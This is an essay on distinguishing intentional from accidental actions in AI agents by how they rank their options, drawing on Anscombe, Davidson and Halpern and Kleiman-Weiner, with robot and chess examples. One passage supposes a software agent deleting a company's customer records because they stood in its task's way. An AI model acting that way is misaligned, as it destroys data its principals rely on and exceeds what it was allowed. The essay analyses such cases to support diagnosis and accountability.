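# Telling intentional from accidental actions in AI agents by how they rank their options

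## Actions, accidents and intentions

An intentional action is something an agent does on purpose. Philosophers have long asked how such actions differ from slips, reflexes and mishaps. People now ask the same about AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out steps such as running a command or sending a message. One family of answers is based on the agent's preferences. An agent with several options will usually prefer some to others, and its ranking of them is evidence about whether it acted on purpose.

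Suppose Ann wants to talk to her sister on Monday, types the right number and reaches her. On Tuesday she wants the same thing but transposes two digits and wakes a stranger. She called her sister intentionally and woke the stranger by accident, though a film of her thumbs would look much the same on both days. Roughly, the difference is that Ann ranked calling her sister above everything else she could have done with the phone, and ranked calling a stranger near the bottom. But this explanation combines several things that need separating.

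### Three things called intention

The word "intention" covers at least three things, which the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe set out at the start of *Intention* (1957). Ann can call her sister intentionally, call with the intention of asking about Christmas, and intend to call again on Sunday, though she has done nothing about it yet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the main task for a theory of intention is to explain how these three are related, and theories differ over which is most basic.

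Donald Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) discusses three notions: acting intentionally, acting with an intention, and intending to do something later. In 1963 the American philosopher took acting with an intention to be basic and assumed that intending to do something later would be easy to explain in terms of it. By 1978 he had found intending the hardest of the three to explain. Someone may intend to build a squirrel house without ever having deliberated about it, and may never pick up a board, which leaves no action to analyse. Davidson came to think that the other two notions depended on intending.

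A ranking of the options open at a given moment is most directly relevant to whether someone acts intentionally, and is less informative about the intention with which they act. In Davidson's example, James goes to church to please his mother. A neighbour might go for the hymns. Both rank going to church first for Sunday morning, so telling their intentions apart requires knowing how each man's ranking would change if James's mother stopped caring or the choir disbanded. A ranking is a poor guide to whether someone intends to do something later. Ann could rank Sunday's call first and still not have settled on making it, which is part of what the philosopher Michael Bratman meant when he argued that intention involves commitment as well as desire.

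### One act under many descriptions

Anscombe's best-known example is a man working a pump. By moving his arm up and down, he pumps water, refills a house's supply and poisons the people who live there, because the water is contaminated. He is also contracting certain muscles and perhaps tapping out a rhythm. On Anscombe's view, an act like this is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who with a single blow struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally.

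To find out which descriptions are the intentional ones, Anscombe proposed asking the agent "Why are you doing that?", meant as a request for a reason for acting. The agent can reject the question in several ways. He may reply "I did not know I was doing that", as the man at the pump might about the rhythm. He may know of the movement only because he noticed it happening. Or the movement may be involuntary, like the jerk of a leg as someone falls asleep. Answering "For no particular reason" does not reject the question, so idle doodling still counts as intentional. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" is a harder case, because it answers a "Why?" with a cause rather than a reason for acting. Anscombe conceded that the line between causes and reasons is not always sharp, since "I put it down because he told me to" seems to give both.

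When the question "Why?" does apply, it can be asked again of each answer. Suppose a man is moving his arm to pump water, pumping to refill a household's supply, and refilling the supply to poison the household. Each answer gives the intention behind the action before it, and the last gives the intention behind them all. Suppose instead that the man knows about the poison but says he did not care about it and was only doing his job. Anscombe thought that this kind of answer does not make the poisoning intentional, though she immediately questioned whether a man can determine his intentions just by saying what they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reaches the opposite conclusion about a similar case, in which a man pumping for wages continues after he learns of the poison. On this account, he poisons the household intentionally even though he does not intend the harm.

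Options, like actions, can be described in more than one way, and the description can change how an agent ranks them. Whoever lists the options therefore partly decides whether an action counts as intentional. If the list of what Ann could have done on Tuesday contains only strings of digits, she may rank the one she typed no lower than any other, but if it includes "wake a stranger", she will rank that option last.

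### Why a matching reason is not enough

Davidson agreed with Anscombe that one action can have several descriptions. In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. The man's wanting to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, even though the flipping and the alerting are the same event.

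Davidson added an account of how a reason explains an action. He held that every action done for a reason has a primary reason, which consists of two attitudes. One is a "pro attitude" toward actions of some kind, a term that covers desires, duties and passing urges. The other is a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, Ann wants to talk to her sister and believes that typing this number will bring that about. Davidson also claimed that the primary reason causes the action.

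Several philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein had denied that reasons cause actions. A. I. Melden held that a reason makes an action intelligible by redescribing it, as when we learn that a driver who raised his arm was signalling a turn. He also argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, and that wanting to signal is not logically distinct from signalling. Davidson replied to this second argument that we can describe an event by its cause without confusing the two. A burn, for example, is by definition caused by heat or something like it, but the heat is still separate from the burn.

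Davidson's positive argument matters most for rankings. A person can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not perform it for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Both pairs of attitudes fit the trip equally well, but he went only because he wanted the haircut. Davidson thought that only causation could explain the difference between having a reason for an action and acting for that reason.

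An action can also match the top of an agent's ranking and still be an accident. Suppose Ann is holding her phone, still wondering whom to call, when her thumb brushes the shortcut that calls her sister. Her sister happens to be the person she most wants to talk to, so the accidental call matches her top-ranked option.

Even when a desire causes an action, the action may not be intentional. Speaks (2004) points out in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, his lecture notes on the 1963 essay, that Davidson gave only necessary conditions for acting intentionally, as Davidson himself said in a footnote. A desire can cause the desired outcome by accident, as when a climber's wish to be rid of his partner unnerves him so much that he lets go of the rope. Davidson despaired of spelling out how a desire must cause an action for the action to be intentional.

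Not everyone accepts that acting for a reason must involve causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an alternative from Löhrer and Sehon, who look at what the agent would have done had things been different. For example, Mary eats asparagus, which is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it without the taste but not without the health benefit, then health was her reason. Löhrer and Sehon think these facts about what she would have done rest on the purposive structure of action, not on mental causes. Whoever is right, the facts are useful because an observer can look for them. Mary's own account of her reason is less reliable, because people can misjudge their motives. Davidson observed that a man who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way, and may be wrong about which motive moved him.

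### Four kinds of accident

People use the word "accident" for at least four different things, and Ann's telephone can produce all of them.

| Kind of accident | Ann's version | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slip of execution | She transposes two digits and wakes a stranger | Her thumbs did not do what she had chosen |
| False belief | She correctly types the number in her address book, which her sister gave up last year | She chose on the strength of something untrue |
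| Bad luck after a sound choice | She calls at an hour when her sister is nearly always awake, and finds her asleep | She had the odds right and the unlikely result came up |
| Side effect | She reaches her sister, and the ringing wakes the baby | She got what she wanted, along with something she was not calling for |

A slip is still something the agent does. Davidson noted that nobody can intentionally misread a sign or miscalculate a sum, since making such a mistake means failing at what one intends. But misreading is still a way of reading. He contrasted this with spilling coffee because somebody jiggles your arm, which is not your action.

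His example of false belief is a man who boards a plane marked "London" to get to England, when the plane is bound for London, Ontario. The man intentionally boarded the plane marked "London", but he did not intentionally board a plane for Ontario. Bad luck differs from false belief because the agent need not have been wrong about anything. Ann knew that her sister might be asleep, thought it unlikely, and would make the same choice again on the same information.

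Side effects fit the word "accident" least well, because an agent can foresee some of them. The man at the switch in Davidson's example did not know about the prowler. The smokers in *A Counterfactual View of Intention* (Compagno, 2024) do know that smoking damages their lungs, though that is not why they smoke.

The slip is the only case in which Ann did something other than what she ranked first. In the other three cases she typed the number she meant to type, but the result was accidental. Whether an agent intended an action is therefore a separate question from whether it intended a given result. An agent intends a result when it acts to bring it about, either as an end or as a means.

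Whether an AI agent caused harm intentionally or by accident matters both for fixing the agent and for deciding who is liable. Suppose a software agent deletes a company's customer records. If it garbled a command, its developers should fix the way it issues commands. If it mistook the live database for a test copy, they should give it better information, and if it was unlucky, they may have nothing to fix. If it deleted the records because they stood in the way of its task, the fault lies in what training has led it to pursue, and fixing the commands will not help. A court deciding who should pay may also need to know which of these happened, because the law generally treats deliberate harm more severely than accidents, although how this would apply to a program is far from settled. Investigators usually arrive afterwards and work from logs. They can put Anscombe's "Why?" to a language model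 and get a fluent reply, but nothing guarantees that the reply describes what produced the act. What the agent would have done if given different options is evidence that does not rely on its own explanation.

### Options, rankings, expected utility and causal models

Davidson acknowledged that each of his pairs of belief and desire gives only one reason for an action, while the agent usually had several conflicting reasons at the time. He thought any serious attempt to predict action from reasons would need a way to weigh those reasons against each other. Decision theory offers one, and the formal tests of intention use its vocabulary.

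An option set is the list of actions an agent could have taken at a given moment, according to some model of the situation. Ann's option set might be calling her sister, texting her, and putting the phone away. A ranking orders the options from most to least desirable for the agent, given what it believes. Ann's ranking might have that same order.

Expected utility is a way of arriving at such a ranking. Take each result that an option might have, multiply its value to the agent by the probability the agent gives it, and add up the products:

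EU(option) = sum over results of P(result, given the option) × U(result)

Suppose Ann values a conversation at 10 and waking her sister at −20, and thinks it 90% likely that her sister is awake. Calling is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. If a text is certain to be worth 5 and putting the phone away is worth 0, she ranks calling first. If she thinks it only 80% likely that her sister is awake, calling is worth 4 and she ranks the text first. Her ranking changes because her beliefs do, even though she wants the same things, so a ranking is no use as evidence until we know what the agent believed.

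A causal model is a set of variables, with equations for what would happen if any of them took another value. Compagno's example has three variables: whether a stove is on, whether the water boils and whether gas burns. The second and third depend on the first, so switching the stove off in the model stops both the boiling and the burning. We can learn from the model that the two results occur together, but not which of them the cook intended. To find that out, Compagno suggests asking what the cook would do if one result could occur without the other. Somebody who wanted boiling water would not bother with a stove that burned gas and left the water cold.

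Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner combined these ideas in a formal definition of intention in 2018. As Compagno quotes them, they assume an agent that has probabilities over causal models and a utility function over outcomes, and that maximises expected utility. Compagno objects that this definition assumes people choose well, when we should first discover from their behaviour what they are aiming at and only then judge their choices. The objection has force, but it does not show that we can do without any assumption of rationality. Davidson argued that we recognise beliefs and desires in a creature only so far as we can fit its movements into a rational pattern. This requirement is much weaker than maximising expected utility, and he thought people could meet it while sometimes acting against their own best judgement.

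## The first test: was the action the agent's best option?

When an agent prefers one option to all the others and then takes it, it has probably acted on purpose. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turned this thought into a definition. An action counts as intended if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent performed it.
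2. The agent had at least two possible actions.
3. No other possible action had a higher expected utility for the agent.

They also use the definition in reverse, so an action the agent performed counts as unintended if it fails the second or third condition. The definition covers only the action itself, and they have a separate one for its results.

### The formula

We can write the third condition like this:

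sum over settings s of P(s) × [U(a in s) − U(a′ in s)] ≥ 0, for every possible action a′

Let a be the action the agent performed and a′ any action it could have performed. A setting s is a causal model together with the background facts it takes as given. The agent is usually unsure which setting it is in, and P(s) is the probability it gave to s before acting. U(a in s) is the value, to the agent, of the whole world that would result if it did a in s. For each setting, we subtract U(a′ in s) from U(a in s) and multiply the difference by P(s). We then add up the results. If the total is zero or more for every a′, no alternative had a higher expected utility than a.

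To work out U(a in s), we set the action variable to a directly and let the model's equations determine everything that depends on it. We therefore count the action's effects and ignore anything it is only a sign of. Suppose a robot tends to take shortcuts when its battery is low. A shortcut is then a sign of a low battery, but the low battery doesn't count against taking the shortcut, because the battery would be just as low on any other route.

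The definition uses only one fact about what actually happened, which is that the agent did a. The probabilities and utilities all date from before the action, so a bad result cannot make an intended action unintended. Because the definition uses "≥", either of two options tied for first place would count as intended.

The calculation takes little computing time. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that the time grows only polynomially with the number of settings and actions. If a developer knows a machine's utility function and beliefs, they could run the calculation after every move.

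### A delivery robot and a vase

A delivery robot is at a junction. It earns 10 for a delivery and loses 0.1 for every second it spends on the way. The short path takes 10 seconds but passes a vase, which the robot thinks it has a 0.3 chance of breaking. The long path takes 20 seconds and passes nothing fragile. If the robot waits at the junction, it earns 0. How it ranks these three options depends on how much it loses for breaking the vase.

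| Option | Expected utility if a broken vase costs 2 | Expected utility if a broken vase costs 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short path | 10 − 1 − 0.6 = 8.4 | 10 − 1 − 6 = 3 |
| Long path | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 2, the short path ranks first, so taking it counts as intended even if the vase breaks. With a penalty of 20, the short path ranks well below the long one. If the robot takes the short path anyway, the action counts as unintended, and its developers should look for a cause such as a steering fault or a garbled command. The ranking switches at a penalty of about 3.3.

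The formula gives the same answer by comparing the two paths in each setting. With a penalty of 2, the short path scores 7 in the setting where it would break the vase, which is 1 less than the long path. It scores 9 in the setting where the vase would survive, which is 1 more. Weighting these differences gives 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 1 = 0.4, which is the gap between the short path's weighted average of 8.4 and the long path's score of 8.

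An agent's ranking of its options depends on its beliefs as well as its penalties. Suppose the robot with the penalty of 20 wrongly thinks that the chance of breaking the vase is only 2%. The short path is then worth 8.6 to it, so if it goes that way and breaks the vase, it took the path on purpose and was mistaken about the risk. When Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame, they allow us to replace the agent's probabilities with the ones it should have had. Their example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings about it. If we did the same when testing for intention, and gave the robot the correct probability of 30%, the short path would be worth 3 and a deliberate turn would look like a malfunction.

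The verdict also depends on which decision rule we assume the agent uses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that maximising expected utility may not be the right rule, and they mention maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case. When the penalty is 2, the worst case is 7 on the short path and 8 on the long one. Maximin therefore ranks the long path first, so taking the short path counts as unintended, although the robot's beliefs and utilities have not changed. They also concede that agents do not have complete probabilities and utilities for us to consult, which is a serious difficulty with trained systems.

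### Which options go on the list

The second condition exists because an action does not seem intended if it was the agent's only option. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of someone with epilepsy, who does not intend to have a seizure because she could not have done otherwise. They find the case of a man acting with a gun to his head less clear. If we list only the action the gunman demands, the man did not intend it. If we add the option of refusing and being shot, he did intend the action, since he preferred it to dying. They leave the choice of which options to list to whoever builds the model.

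The longer list seems right. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint knows what he is doing and does it to stay alive. If he discovered that the gun was a toy, he would probably keep the wallet. The gun affects how much we should blame him, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame already allows for this, because it falls as the alternatives become worse for the agent. For example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, so he deserves little blame for letting Tom die. We can excuse the man with the wallet in the same way and still say that he had a choice.

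Small changes to the robot's list of options can change whether an action counts as intended. When the penalty is 20, taking the short path scores 3 and counts as unintended only because the long path is available and scores 8. If the modeller forgets to list the long path, the only alternative is waiting, which scores 0, so taking the short path counts as intended.

The list of options can also be too long. Suppose the penalty is 2 and the robot has an arm that could move the vase aside in 5 seconds before the robot takes the short path. This would be worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, slightly more than the 8.4 for driving straight past. If the modeller adds this option, driving straight past becomes unintended. But suppose the robot's planner only compares routes, and moving things is never among its options. The robot then did exactly what its planner chose, so it would be strange to call the action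 an accident just because a better option existed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the options as the actions that the agent can choose among, which leaves it unclear whether a robot can choose a manoeuvre that its planner never generates. To tell choices from malfunctions, the modeller should list the options that the agent's own decision process compared.

### The nephew who runs over his uncle

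Even with a good list of options, an agent might do what it ranked first without doing it intentionally. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave a well-known example. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Thinking about the plan agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis's desire to kill his uncle led to his uncle's death, but he did not kill him intentionally.

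Other formal accounts have had difficulty with this case, including Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's 1990 logic of intention, which required an extra condition to deal with it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think their definition handles it without one. Louis presumably thought it very unlikely that the pedestrian was his uncle. Given that belief, he would have preferred not to hit the pedestrian, so hitting him was not the best option and counts as unintended.

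This verdict is right, but it depends on Louis not knowing that the pedestrian is his uncle, rather than on his losing control of the car. Suppose killing his uncle is worth 100 to him, killing a stranger is worth −50, and failure is worth 0. If his plan has a 40% chance of working, driving on is worth 40. If he thinks the pedestrian is his uncle with probability p, hitting the pedestrian is worth 100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50, which exceeds 40 when p is above 0.6. So if Louis sees his uncle's coat and becomes 70% sure, hitting the pedestrian becomes his best option, and losing control of the car counts as intended, even though he is no more able to steer than before.

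### The climber who loses his grip

Davidson's climber wants to be rid of his partner, and this wish unnerves him so much that he lets go of the rope. A false belief can't explain this case away. He knows that loosening his hold would free him of his partner's weight, but he never chose to loosen it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give him a more urgent motive in their retelling, where his partner has lost his footing and the climber can save himself from falling to his death by letting go.

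Letting go is therefore the climber's best option, and he does let go. They reply, using the second condition, that he had no alternative at the moment he let go, so he did not let go intentionally. If he had stayed calm, he would have had alternatives, and the same movement at the same moment could have been intentional.

This reply is not entirely ad hoc, since the condition also covers seizures, and a hand that opens from shock is much like a seizure. But we need some way to know that the climber had no alternative. He was strong enough to hold on, and a second earlier he could have done so. If we exclude holding on from his options only because he did not let go on purpose, we have assumed the answer that the test was supposed to give. A better reason to exclude it would be that his hand would have opened even if he had decided to hold on. That is a fact about his control over his hand,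 and in principle we could establish it without knowing what he intended.

Understood this way, the reply would also have handled Louis's case better than the one Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner gave. Louis had lost control of the car, so he had no more choice than the climber, whatever he believed about the pedestrian. They compare hitting the pedestrian with not hitting him, as though Louis could still steer.

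But the reply does not cover every version of the climber's case. Suppose the shock only weakens his grip, and he could tighten it again if he thought to. He then has two options, and letting go is the better one, but he lets go without choosing to.

The second condition can also rule out actions that are plainly intentional. A calm climber might decide to let go and do so, unaware that his hand was about to cramp open at that moment. He could not have held on, so according to the second condition he did not let go intentionally. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this kind of case famous in 1969. In one version, Jones poisons Smith's drink without knowing that a man called Black would otherwise have made sure that Jones killed Smith. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count the poisoning as intended, but this case is easier for them than the climber's would be, because Black planned to persuade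 Jones to shoot Smith, so Jones could still have left the drink alone.

We might list the options that the agent thinks he has. The calm climber thinks he could hold on, so he has two options and his action correctly counts as intended. But until his hand opened, the unnerved climber probably also thought he could hold on, so his action wrongly counts as intended too. Listing the agent's real options instead would misjudge the calm climber.

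### A fault that picks the best option

The same problem arises with machines. Suppose the penalty for the vase is 2. The robot reaches the junction, and a faulty motor swings it onto the short path before its planner has compared the routes. Given the robot's utilities and beliefs, the short path is worth more than either alternative, so the turn counts as intended. We could exclude this case by saying that a robot with a faulty motor has no alternatives, but an investigator would then have to find the fault before applying the test, and one purpose of the test is to help find faults.

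One such case is enough to show that the definition of intentional action is wrong, but it weakens the test as evidence much less. Suppose that motor faults occur on 1% of trips and send the robot to one of its three options at random, and that the robot takes its best option on all other trips. A third of the faults will send it to its best option, so faults will cause only about 1 in 300 of the trips on which it takes that option.

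With more options, a random fault would match the best one less often, so a match would be even stronger evidence of intention. But real faults may not be random. If the motor always jams to the left and the short path is on the left, every fault will match, and the figure rises to 1 in 100.

### Requiring the ranking to cause the action

An obvious fix is to add a fourth condition: the agent performed the action because it ranked first. Davidson required something similar when he held that a reason must cause the action it explains. This condition rules out the case of the faulty motor, which would have swung the robot onto the short path however the robot ranked its options. Investigators can test for it by raising the vase penalty to 20, so that the long path ranks first, and seeing whether the robot still takes the short one.

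The repair does not help with Louis or the climber, because their desires did cause what happened. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, in which a desire causes the desired outcome, but in a way that makes it an accident.

A robot's ranking can also cause the matching action by accident. Suppose the planner ranks the short path first, but the computation draws so much current that the wheel controller resets, and the reset happens to turn the wheels left, onto the short path. The ranking caused the turn, and the turn matched the ranking, but the planner's command never reached the wheels. Changing the penalty so that the long path ranks first might not expose the fault. If the planner draws less current with that ranking, the controller will not reset, and the robot will take the long path as directed.

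Adding an intention between the ranking and the movement does not solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* describes someone who intends to shake as a signal to a confederate. The intention makes him so nervous that he shakes, so it causes the shaking even though he does not shake intentionally.

With the shaker and the climber, the chain goes wrong before the agent has done anything, but it can also go wrong later. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at someone he wants to kill and misses widely, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample his victim to death. He fired the gun intentionally, and if firing was his best option, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition correctly counts the shot as intentional. The killing, however, was accidental. The philosophers Alfred Mele and Paul Moser suggest that an agent brings about such a result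 intentionally only if events roughly follow the agent's plan, and the stampede was not part of the gunman's plan. This suggestion helps little with the climber, who had not yet adopted a plan to let go.

### What the right kind of cause might be

Philosophers have tried several ways to say how a desire or intention must cause a movement if the movement is to be intentional. Mele proposed that forming the intention should be the proximate cause of the action, which would leave no room for an attack of nerves in between. But every action has intermediate causes, such as the nerve signals that open a hand or the motor controllers that carry out a robot's plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* points out that intermediate causes are a problem only when they are of the wrong kind, so we still need to know which kind that is.

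Another approach is to examine how the movement responds to circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* credits versions of it to Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith. A climber who lets go deliberately would open his hand differently if the rope were sticky, and would change what he was doing if he noticed a safety latch fastening the rope to his hips. The unnerved climber's hand would make the same movement in either case. Frankfurt and Kieran Setiya make the related proposal that a desire must keep guiding the movement after starting it.

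This approach suits machines well, because investigators can vary the circumstances and watch what happens. If they put a box on the short path, a robot under its planner's control will steer round it. The robot whose controller has reset will drive into it, even though its ranking caused the turn. The method works less well for very brief actions. Once a software agent has issued a command to delete a file, it may have no further control over the deletion, and investigators would have to rerun the situation after changing something, such as the file's name or contents.

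Schlosser, in *Bending it Like Beckham*, defends a solution that relies on mental states having their effects because of their content, meaning what they are about. A desire to let go of the rope should open the hand because it is a desire to let go. The climber is a problem for any simple version of this idea, since the content of his thought about letting go is what upset him. A defender could reply that the content must make a difference at every step, up to the movement of the hand. The shock that opened the climber's fingers would fail this requirement if a falling rock could have given him the same shock with the same effect.

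Philosophers still don't agree on a solution to the problem of deviance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* lists several, including Anscombe, who doubt that one is possible. It adds that rival theories of action may face similar problems, so abandoning the causal theory might not avoid them.

### Horst's objection to causal theories

Horst (2015), in *Actions and accidents*, argues that causal theories of intentional action have a deeper problem than a missing condition. He observes that when someone acts intentionally, it is no accident that she is doing what she intends to do. Any theory of intentional action has to explain this, and he argues that causal theories are ill-equipped to do so for systematic reasons.

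The difficulty may be systematic, because a causal theorist usually describes a mental state and a movement separately and then looks for the right link between them. This leaves two separate facts, that the state caused the movement and that the movement fits what the state was about. In the climber's case both are true, but it is a coincidence that they are true together. A new condition on the link may exclude the climber, but somebody can then look for a causal chain that meets the condition and is still an accident, as happened with the robot whose controller resets. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is even more exposed to this objection, because it requires only that the action fit the ranking and sets no condition on the link.

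On Horst's account, intentions are still causes, but of a special kind, because an intention could not be what it is without representing its effect. A spark, by contrast, can start a fire without representing anything. If Horst is right, an intention to let go of the rope causes the letting go as the very thing it represents, so the fit between intention and action needs no separate explanation.

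A sceptic might say that this describes the non-accidental connection without explaining it. Failed attempts are also a difficulty. When Ann transposed two digits, her intention represented a call to her sister but caused a call to a stranger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, some philosophers treat mere intending as a defective form of intentional action, much as others treat mere belief as a defective form of knowledge. On that view, Ann's intention could have failed to do what intentions essentially do.

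However, the proposal gives an investigator few new ways to test a robot. To find out whether a robot's turn had the special kind of cause that Horst describes, the investigator would still have to change the penalty, put a box on the path and see what the robot does. A robot could pass every such check because of a lucky fault, but each further check it passes makes this less likely.

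## Intentional actions that are not the best option

The examples of the climber and the faulty motor showed that an action can match an agent's top-ranked option by accident. People also seem to act on purpose when they pick between things they like equally, smoke despite thinking they shouldn't, miscalculate, or stick to plans they would no longer choose. Yet Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition rules out intentionally taking an option that isn't the best, because it counts an action as unintended if any alternative had a higher expected utility. Investigators would rely on this half of the definition to spot malfunctions.

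### Ties

In a story named after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, a hungry ass stands midway between two identical bales of hay and cannot decide which to eat. In *Don't Be an Ass*, Champagne (2015) notes that al-Ghazali had earlier described a man choosing which of two equally tempting dates to eat, and concluded that people must be able to select one of two similar things.

In 1977, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing. By their definition, quoted in Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*, we choose when differences in our preferences determine what we take. When we are indifferent between the options, we can only pick. Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* gives the example of a bowl of identical candies, offered to someone who may take one and would rather have one than none. She adds that picking need not be trivial, since important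 options can also be evenly balanced.

Suppose Ben values any candy at 3 and going without at 0. No alternative ranks above the candy he takes, so taking it counts as intended. This seems right, because he reached for it knowingly and can answer Anscombe's "Why?" by saying that he wanted a candy. But his ranking explains only why he took a candy rather than none, not why he took this one. Champagne argues that adding "indifference" to the calculation cannot explain that choice either, because indifference may come before an action but cannot explain which action ended it.

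Other philosophers look for a hidden difference between the options. Leibniz thought that small perceptions we do not notice always incline us toward one option, and Jon Elster suggested that one option may catch the eye. Champagne objects that this turns picking back into choosing. But the nearest candy might catch Ben's eye and cause him to take it without his preferring it to the others.

A tie also makes some slips undetectable. If Ben reaches for the candy on the left but someone bumps his arm and he takes the one on the right, the test still counts this as intended because he ranks the two candies equally. His ranking can help us distinguish taking a candy from knocking over the bowl, but we can't use it to tell which of the two candies he meant to take.

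Near-ties between options can also cause accidents. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who wrote *Buridan's Principle*, suspects that people sometimes drive into telephone poles because they cannot decide in time whether to go left or right. The test correctly counts such a crash as unintended, because passing the pole on either side would have been better. But the driver may have had no trouble steering and no false beliefs. When a robot hits a pole, investigators should therefore check whether it had two nearly equally good routes, as well as whether its steering failed.

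Ties caused more trouble for Davidson's later theory, which treats an intention as an all-out judgement that an action is desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* sets out Bratman's objection. If Ben must judge one candy better than all the others, he cannot intend to take any of them. If he need only judge it no worse than the others, he can intend to take the left one and also the right one, though he knows he is allowed only one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this second problem because they test an action that has already happened. Their test could not be used to find out which candy Ben intended to take before he reached for it.

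### Options that no single scale can rank

Suppose a student could become a concert pianist or a mathematician, and prefers neither career to the other. The offer of a slightly better piano would not settle the matter, as it would if the two careers were exactly tied. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par". Expected utility cannot represent them, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers must be either equal or unequal. Ullmann-Margalit (2007), in *Difficult Choices*, argues that if our aim is to maximise some value, a choice can be difficult only because the calculation is hard. The student's difficulty seems to be of another kind. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* points out that in hard cases like this one, picking arbitrarily seems wrong.

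A defender of the ranking test can assign the student several utility functions, one for each way she might reasonably weigh music against mathematics. One option then ranks above another only if it scores higher on all of them.

| Option | If she gives music more weight | If she gives mathematics more weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pianist | 9 | 5 |
| Pianist with a better piano | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Mathematician | 6 | 8 |
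| Office clerk | 3 | 3 |

The better piano makes the musical career more attractive, but still not better than the mathematical one, and both careers are better than being a clerk. If the student can have the better piano, she can intentionally become either a pianist with that piano or a mathematician, because no option is better than either of these. If she finds herself enrolled as a trainee clerk, she should suspect that it happened by accident, perhaps through a mistake with the forms.

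This repair still requires that no alternative was better, but no longer requires the chosen option to score at least as high as every other. Ties and incomparable options therefore don't refute the ranking test, but they weaken it as evidence. The more options an agent cannot rank against each other, the more of its actions will pass the test.

### Acting against one's own judgement

In a 1970 essay, Davidson describes a man who has just settled into bed when he remembers that he has not brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, skipping one night will do little harm, and getting up will spoil his rest. He judges that, all things considered, he would do better to stay in bed, but he gets up and brushes his teeth on purpose anyway. Philosophers call intentionally acting against one's own better judgment akrasia, or weakness of will.

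If the man's utilities record his judgement, the ranking test counts brushing his teeth as unintended, which is plainly wrong. Davidson set out the problem as three claims that are each plausible but seem inconsistent together:

1. If someone wants to do x more than y, and believes he is free to do either, then he will do x intentionally if he does either intentionally.
2. If someone judges that x would be better than y, he wants to do x more than y.
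3. People sometimes intentionally do what they judge to be worse.

Davidson tried to keep all three by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. The man judges that staying in bed is better given all the reasons he considers relevant. But his all-out judgement, which Davidson identifies with the man's intention, favours brushing his teeth. If a ranking records all-out judgements, brushing comes first and the test correctly classifies it as intentional.

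Few philosophers have accepted this solution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. It seems possible to conclude outright that quitting smoking is better and still light a cigarette on purpose. Davidson would have to say that anyone who does so has not really reached that conclusion, but we would need a reason to believe this other than the fact that they smoked.

A simpler defence gives up the second claim and ranks options by how strongly the agent desires them. The smoker thinks quitting is better, but at this moment she wants the cigarette more. But if we know what an agent wanted most only from what she did, every action will pass the test as intentional, including Ann's misdialled call to a stranger.

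The defence works only if we can measure desire another way. We could find out how far the smoker would walk to buy cigarettes, or how much she would pay. Suppose she regularly buys them at £15 a packet but refuses at £30. If she then pays £30 for a packet, we should ask whether she misread the price or wanted a cigarette more than usual. A ranking based on her earlier choices is informative because a later choice could conflict with it.

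Weakness of will shows that an agent can intentionally do something other than what it judges best, but not that it can intentionally do something it wants less than an available alternative. Investigators who ask an agent which option is best may therefore learn what it judges best but not what moves it to act.

### A chess program that plays a losing move

Suppose a chess program looks six moves ahead and scores each option in pawns. It gives +1.0 to capturing a pawn, +0.9 to castling and +0.2 to retreating a knight. It captures the pawn, and nine moves later it loses its queen and then the game. With perfect play, capturing the pawn loses and the other two moves draw. The program still captured the pawn on purpose, though it was not trying to lose, as a program designed to let a child win might have been.

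Which ranking we use determines what the test tells us about the capture.

| Ranking | Capture | Castle | Retreat | Moves that would count as intended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The program's own estimate | +1.0 | +0.9 | +0.2 | Capture |
| Perfect calculation | Loss | Draw | Draw | Castle or retreat |
| Its own estimate, with a tolerance of 0.3 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +0.2 | Capture or castle |

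Ranking moves by perfect calculation does not distinguish playing badly from malfunctioning. It would count most of a weak program's mistakes as unintended, and it would count a perfect reply as intended even if a hardware fault happened to produce it.

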